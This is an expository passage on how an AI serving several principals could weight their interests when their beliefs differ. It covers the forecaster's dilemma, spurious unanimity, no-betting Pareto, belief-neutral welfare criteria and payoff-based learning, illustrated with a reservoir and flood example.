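Two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. According to the institute, this was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Ben had the same advantage when he called pump failures impossible.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only after a disaster has the opposite fault. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines showing that people tend to do this. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior judgment. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in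 2015. The earthquake did not prove that the scientists had misjudged its probability, since events with a one in a thousand chance sometimes happen.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. An honest forecaster judged in this way can look worse than someone who always predicts calamity.

Suppose Rosa and Sam forecast financial crises for a century. Twenty of the years have warning signs and a 20% chance of a crisis. The other 80 have a 1.25% chance. Rosa knows this and gives the correct probability every year. Sam says 95% every year. As expected, four crises come in years with warning signs and one comes in a year without them. Their total log scores, where a number closer to zero is better, are as follows.

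| Years counted | Rosa | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 years with a crisis | −10.8 | −0.3 |
| The 95 years without one | −4.6 | −284.6 |
| All 100 years | −15.4 | −284.9 |

In the five crisis years, Rosa never put the chance of a crisis above 20%, while Sam predicted all five. If an AI updated the weights only in those years, Sam's odds over Rosa would rise by a factor of nearly 40,000. But over the whole century, he falls 269 nats behind her.

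Rosa's forecasts look bad in the crisis years, although she made no mistakes. On average she gave those years a 16% chance of a crisis, and all of them had one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* shows that this bias appears whenever someone sorts forecasts by outcome. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts of extreme events then seem too mild.

Sorting the years by forecast avoids the bias. A crisis followed in 4 of the 20 years when Rosa said 20%, and in 1 of the 80 years when she said 1.25%. When Sam said 95%, a crisis followed 5% of the time.

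The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes in their simulation predictable enough, the honest forecaster also beat the extremist on the extreme cases. If Rosa could have predicted crises with near certainty, people who remember only the crises would still have rated her well.

Sorting by forecast also requires many forecasts. Rosa's forecast of 1.25% was exactly right, but there was a 37% chance that none of those 80 years would have a crisis. Her record would then have looked no better than that of someone who had forecast zero. There will never be a set of past cases to sort for human extinction.

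## Rules that would stop accurate forecasts from buying control

Accuracy about everyday events seems to be a poor guide to who is right about catastrophes, so one remedy is to stop such accuracy from shifting control of the AI. The principals would probably object, because when they sign the agreement, each expects to gain from the shifts.

Critch and Russell prove this for the owners of the cake robot, who each expected 27 units from their bet. Under any fixed weights, at least one owner expects no more than 20. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, both expect exactly 20.

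When the reservoir is kept partly empty, Olga, the dam's owner, loses 1 unit a day and the town gains 100, by Paul's correct estimate of the flood risk. With fixed equal weights, the AI would keep it partly empty every day, instead of stopping whenever Olga's odds over Paul pass 100 to 1.

A forecaster who has the true probabilities and starts level with a rival has at most a 1% chance of ever falling behind by a factor of 100. Paul thinks he is that forecaster. He expects the AI to skip the precaution on about two days in total, which would cost him 200 units. Olga expects the AI to skip it on about 8,900 of the first 10,000 days, which would save her 8,900 units. If she pays Paul 1,000 units to accept shifting weights, both expect to come out ahead. But Paul is wrong about electricity prices, so the AI will skip the precaution on about 8,800 of those days on average, and he will lose about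 880,000 units.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls an agreement like this one "spurious unanimity", meaning that people prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other. In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers a poor country a free bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. Everyone else wants it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

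The argument is that an outside observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and a preference alone isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, which conflict in this case. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer has to find out what it would do. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

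*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) makes a similar point with two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to turn $1 into $1.33. At least one of them must be wrong about oil, whereas the fruit traders just have different tastes.

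Gilboa and colleagues point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's beliefs as irrational, which they do much less with tastes. They raise this against the view that probabilities are only a device for describing people's choices, so differences in belief deserve the same respect as differences in taste, though they accept that this view is coherent.

A better defence of the AI's principals is that they are entitled to make a bad bet. Mongin separates the claim that a shared preference shows what is best from the democratic claim that people may decide for themselves, and criticises only the first. Consent seems a good enough reason to let Ann and Bill bet their own money. It is a weaker defence of Paul's deal, because the townspeople bear the loss and may never have agreed to the deal.

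Mongin finds a problem even with the narrower rule of respecting unanimity only when people agree about the probabilities as well as the values. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. Both then say there is only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. An observer who believed them would be badly wrong, because each would say this only after drawing a white ball, which means the number drawn was two.

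The urn problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own. Critch and Russell's theorem covers only principals who have already done this, so it avoids the problem, but Mongin's main objection still applies.

### Two tests for a bet

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a change should count as an improvement only if it meets two requirements:

- Everyone the change affects prefers it by their own beliefs.
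- There is some single belief that would make all of them prefer it if they all held it.

The oil bet meets the first requirement but not the second. If the chance of a high price is p, Ann gains 2p − 1 dollars on average and Bill gains 1 − 2p. These always add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

The second requirement, the no-betting condition, still allows people who disagree to share risks. In another example, Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that would net $10 million if it succeeded. She thinks the chance of success is 90%. Barry, an investor, thinks it is 30% but puts up the money in return for half the profit. Both would expect to gain at any chance of success above one in six, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

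*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with two economists betting on what a pillow is filled with. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out who is right, and the winner will spend $50 replacing it. Each expects to gain $35, but together they will lose $50 whoever is right.

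Their belief-neutral criterion generalises this. A planner calculates everybody's expected utility using the same belief, then repeats the calculation for every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs are normally all the weighted averages of the parties' own. One option is superior to another if its total expected utility is never lower, and is higher under at least one of these beliefs. Not betting on the pillow is therefore superior to betting. In a second version of the criterion, which doesn't add up utilities, an outcome is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would help someone and hurt nobody. Under Joe's belief, for example, Bob could give him $80, and both would do better than with the bet.

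The two tests differ on the oil bet. Under the belief-neutral criterion, the bet is no worse than not betting if Ann and Bill care only about their average winnings, because these total $2 under every belief. If they dislike risk, the bet is worse, because it makes both incomes uncertain without raising the total. The cake bet fails both tests because it always yields 30 units in total, while an equal split yields 40.

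Olga's payment to Paul for accepting shifting weights is a harder case. The deal meets the no-betting condition because both would gain if floods came only once in 100 million days. Neither of them believes floods are that rare, and Olga's estimate of one in a million is closer to the truth, but the condition requires only that there be some probability of floods at which both would gain.

The deal fails the belief-neutral test. At Olga's estimate, Paul loses an average of 1 unit for each day without the precaution, exactly what Olga saves. At any estimate between hers and his, he loses more than she saves. But if Olga thought floods were even rarer, the total would rise under her beliefs and fall under Paul's, so the criterion would not rank the deal as better or worse.

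Brunnermeier and colleagues criticise the no-betting approach for leaving the pillow bet unranked. Under that approach, the bet doesn't count as an improvement, but leaving the pillow alone doesn't count as better either, because Joe and Bob both prefer to bet. Gilboa and colleagues are unwilling to tell people that they would be better off with something they don't want, given their own beliefs. They also object to considering only averages of the parties' beliefs, because if any party can be wrong, all of them can be.

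Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that a planner can widen the range of beliefs when there is reason to. They accept that their criterion is paternalistic and intend it only for cases where the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted. When the criterion gives no ranking, they advise the planner not to intervene.

The no-betting condition also has a loophole, as Gilboa and colleagues point out. Suppose Abigail and Bart have 2 units each and can invest everything in a joint project. It pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in one state, Bart 3 and Abigail nothing in another, and each of them 4 in a third. Each is certain that the state that pays only them will occur. The project is in effect a bet that destroys a unit of wealth, but it passes the condition because both would expect to gain if they thought all three states equally likely. The principals of an AI could disguise a bet in the same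 way, by adding a clause that promises both of them a large payoff in an event neither expects.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) close this loophole in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* by requiring everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. The reservoir deal would then fail, because Paul would lose under Olga's beliefs. However, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original condition might already be too narrow for people who can't settle on a single probability.

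### Rewarding good results instead of good forecasts

Both tests apply to an agreement before anyone signs it. Another approach keeps selection but changes it so that influence goes to the beliefs that lead to the best actions.

Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, show that rewarding earnings can differ from rewarding accurate forecasts. A coin lands heads 70% of the time, and Alice earns a dollar whenever she guesses the result. She considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 45% or 90%. The 45% model is slightly closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.13 nats against 0.15, so a Bayesian settles on it, always guesses tails and earns 30 cents a round on average. Someone who believed the 90% model would always guess heads and average 70 cents.

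In this game, the size of a forecasting error matters only if it changes the guess. Massari and Newton therefore propose a rule that multiplies a model's weight by e raised to the payoff that the model's recommended action would have earned. In the coin game, this rule moves the log odds towards the 90% model by an average of 0.4 a round, whereas Bayes' rule moves them the other way by 0.026. The two rules agree for a log-utility investor dividing a stake between heads and tails, because that investor's payoff is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome.

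The two approaches can also lead to different choices because actions affect the evidence. In an example Massari and Newton take from Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller knows that demand follows a straight line but has ruled out the true line. After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. After a long time at the high price, the best-fitting lines predict sales of about 27 to 30 at the low price, so the seller lowers it again. A seller who learned from revenue would keep charging 2.

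Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study the same issue in a population. Each generation fits its models to the previous generation's experience and acts on the result, and models that lead to higher payoffs spread. If a few people adopt a broader model that fits the data better but leads them to a worse action, that model may die out. This can happen when people drop one false assumption, keep their others and overcorrect. Even if users of a broader model earn less, their unusual actions may produce evidence that leads everyone else to a better choice.

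Some errors survive any such challenge. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that if people correctly predict the results of what they do, no new model can displace theirs, even if they are wrong about actions nobody takes. For example, suppose an AI has always kept the reservoir partly empty, and a principal wrongly thinks a flood would do little damage to the town if the reservoir were full. The principal will never make a wrong prediction about what the AI observes.

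Payoffs are not always a good guide to the truth either. Fudenberg and Lanzani report that a correct model can do worse than some wrong ones in the games studied in He and Libgober's *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*. In the coin game, someone who believes the chance of heads is 90% earns as much as someone who believes the true 70%. But if offered a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar on heads, the person who believes 90% will buy it and lose 10 cents on average. Massari and Newton (2022), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, later proposed a learning rule that considers both fit and payoff.

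### Before the first flood

Selection by payoff looks promising for the reservoir, because an error about electricity prices doesn't affect a model's payoff if no decision depends on it. Suppose again that Olga and Paul both want to minimise total cost, and that the precaution costs 2 units a day and an unprepared flood costs a million. Each quiet day puts Paul's model, which recommends the precaution, 2 units behind Olga's, and each flood puts it about a million ahead. One flood outweighs 500,000 quiet days, compared with about 46,500 if the AI uses the log score to rate their flood forecasts.

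But Olga's model does better every day until the first flood. How fast she gains influence depends on how the designers convert units of cost into nats. If they choose a scale on which one flood changes the odds by a factor of 100, then 10,000 quiet days change them by only about 10%, and the AI keeps taking the precaution. If they count each unit as one nat, the AI stops taking it within three days. So before they have seen a flood, the designers need to know roughly how bad one could be to choose a sensible scale.

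The AI cannot learn from the payoff of a catastrophe that destroys it. Simulations and near misses could substitute for that payoff, but someone would have to estimate how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and the principals may disagree about that estimate.

The method also needs a payoff that everyone accepts. In the original example, Olga loses nothing in a flood, so her payoffs would never count against her model. If the AI adds her payoffs to Paul's, it must first decide how much each principal's interests matter, which is what the priority weights were meant to determine.

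### Four designs for an AI

An AI's designers could also directly limit how much control a forecaster gains by forecasting accurately. The table shows four such designs applied to the reservoir, with shifting weights for comparison.

| Design | Origin | If the precaution is worth 10 times its cost | If it is worth 100 times its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights | Critch and Russell | Stops after about 440 days | Stops after about 890 days |
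| Fixed equal weights | The literature (Harsanyi's theorem) | Continues | Continues |
| No weight below 1% | Invented for this comparison | Stops after about 440 days | Continues |
| Updating on floods only | Illustration based on an idea in the literature | At most a 10% chance of ever stopping | At most a 1% chance of ever stopping |
| Reserved say over floods | Invented for this comparison | Continues | Continues |

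Fixed weights leave out the bets that the principals would like to make, and they remove the penalty for exaggeration. If Paul claimed that the daily chance of a flood was 1%, an AI with fixed equal weights would spend up to 10,000 of Olga's units a day on preventing it, for as long as the agreement lasted. With shifting weights, the exaggeration would reduce his influence by a factor of 100 within about 16 months, compared with honest reporting. Fixed weights also can't stop the principals from betting privately. After an even split of the cake, Bob could still give Alice his half if it was red and take hers if it was green.

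A floor on each principal's weight lets the AI respond to forecasting success up to a point. If the floor is 1%, Olga's odds over Paul stop at 99 to 1, and the AI keeps taking any precaution worth more than 99 times its cost. One flood then makes their weights roughly equal again. A floor of 10% would protect any precaution worth more than nine times its cost, but Olga would pay for more of Paul's mistakes.

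A principal at the floor has no influence left to lose, so it has no reason to be honest. If Paul then claimed a 50% daily chance of a flood, the AI would impose costs of up to about 5,000 units a day on Olga. The town could also register ten departments as separate principals, which would give them a combined floor of 10%.

Updating only on agreed questions has a source in economics. Gilboa and colleagues describe earlier work by Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler in which unanimity counts only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. A decision-maker who follows this rule averages people's utilities and, separately, their probabilities. For an AI, however, an observation never changes the weights on its two principals' goals if both give it the same probability, so updating only on agreed questions, taken literally, leaves those weights fixed.

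However, if the AI updates the averaged forecast by Bayes' rule, Olga's success at predicting electricity prices still leads it to judge the danger to Paul almost entirely by her beliefs, even though his interests keep their full weight.

The version in the table, which ignores electricity prices, discards useful evidence and gives each principal a reason to push for questions they expect to do well on. Principals can also copy each other's forecasts. If the list included near floods, Olga could adopt Paul's forecasts for those and keep her own for floods, and the AI would again have to wait for a flood to tell them apart.

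A reserved say would let the weights shift for most decisions but return them to their starting values whenever a decision could affect a grave risk. This protects Paul well when he is right. But if floods came once in 10 million days, each unit spent on the precaution would prevent only a tenth of a unit of damage on average, and Olga would have to keep paying however much evidence accumulated. Principals would also have an incentive to call ordinary disputes grave. Limiting how much each could spend this way would help, because money spent on a pretended fear would not be available for a real one. A veto would be riskier than a reserved say. If emptying the reservoir quickly might drown people downstream, two principals could block each other's decisions while the water rose.

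The principals might also bargain away any of these protections. Olga could offer Paul the same 1,000 units to give one up, and he would again think he had made a good deal. To prevent this, a third party would have to forbid the sale.
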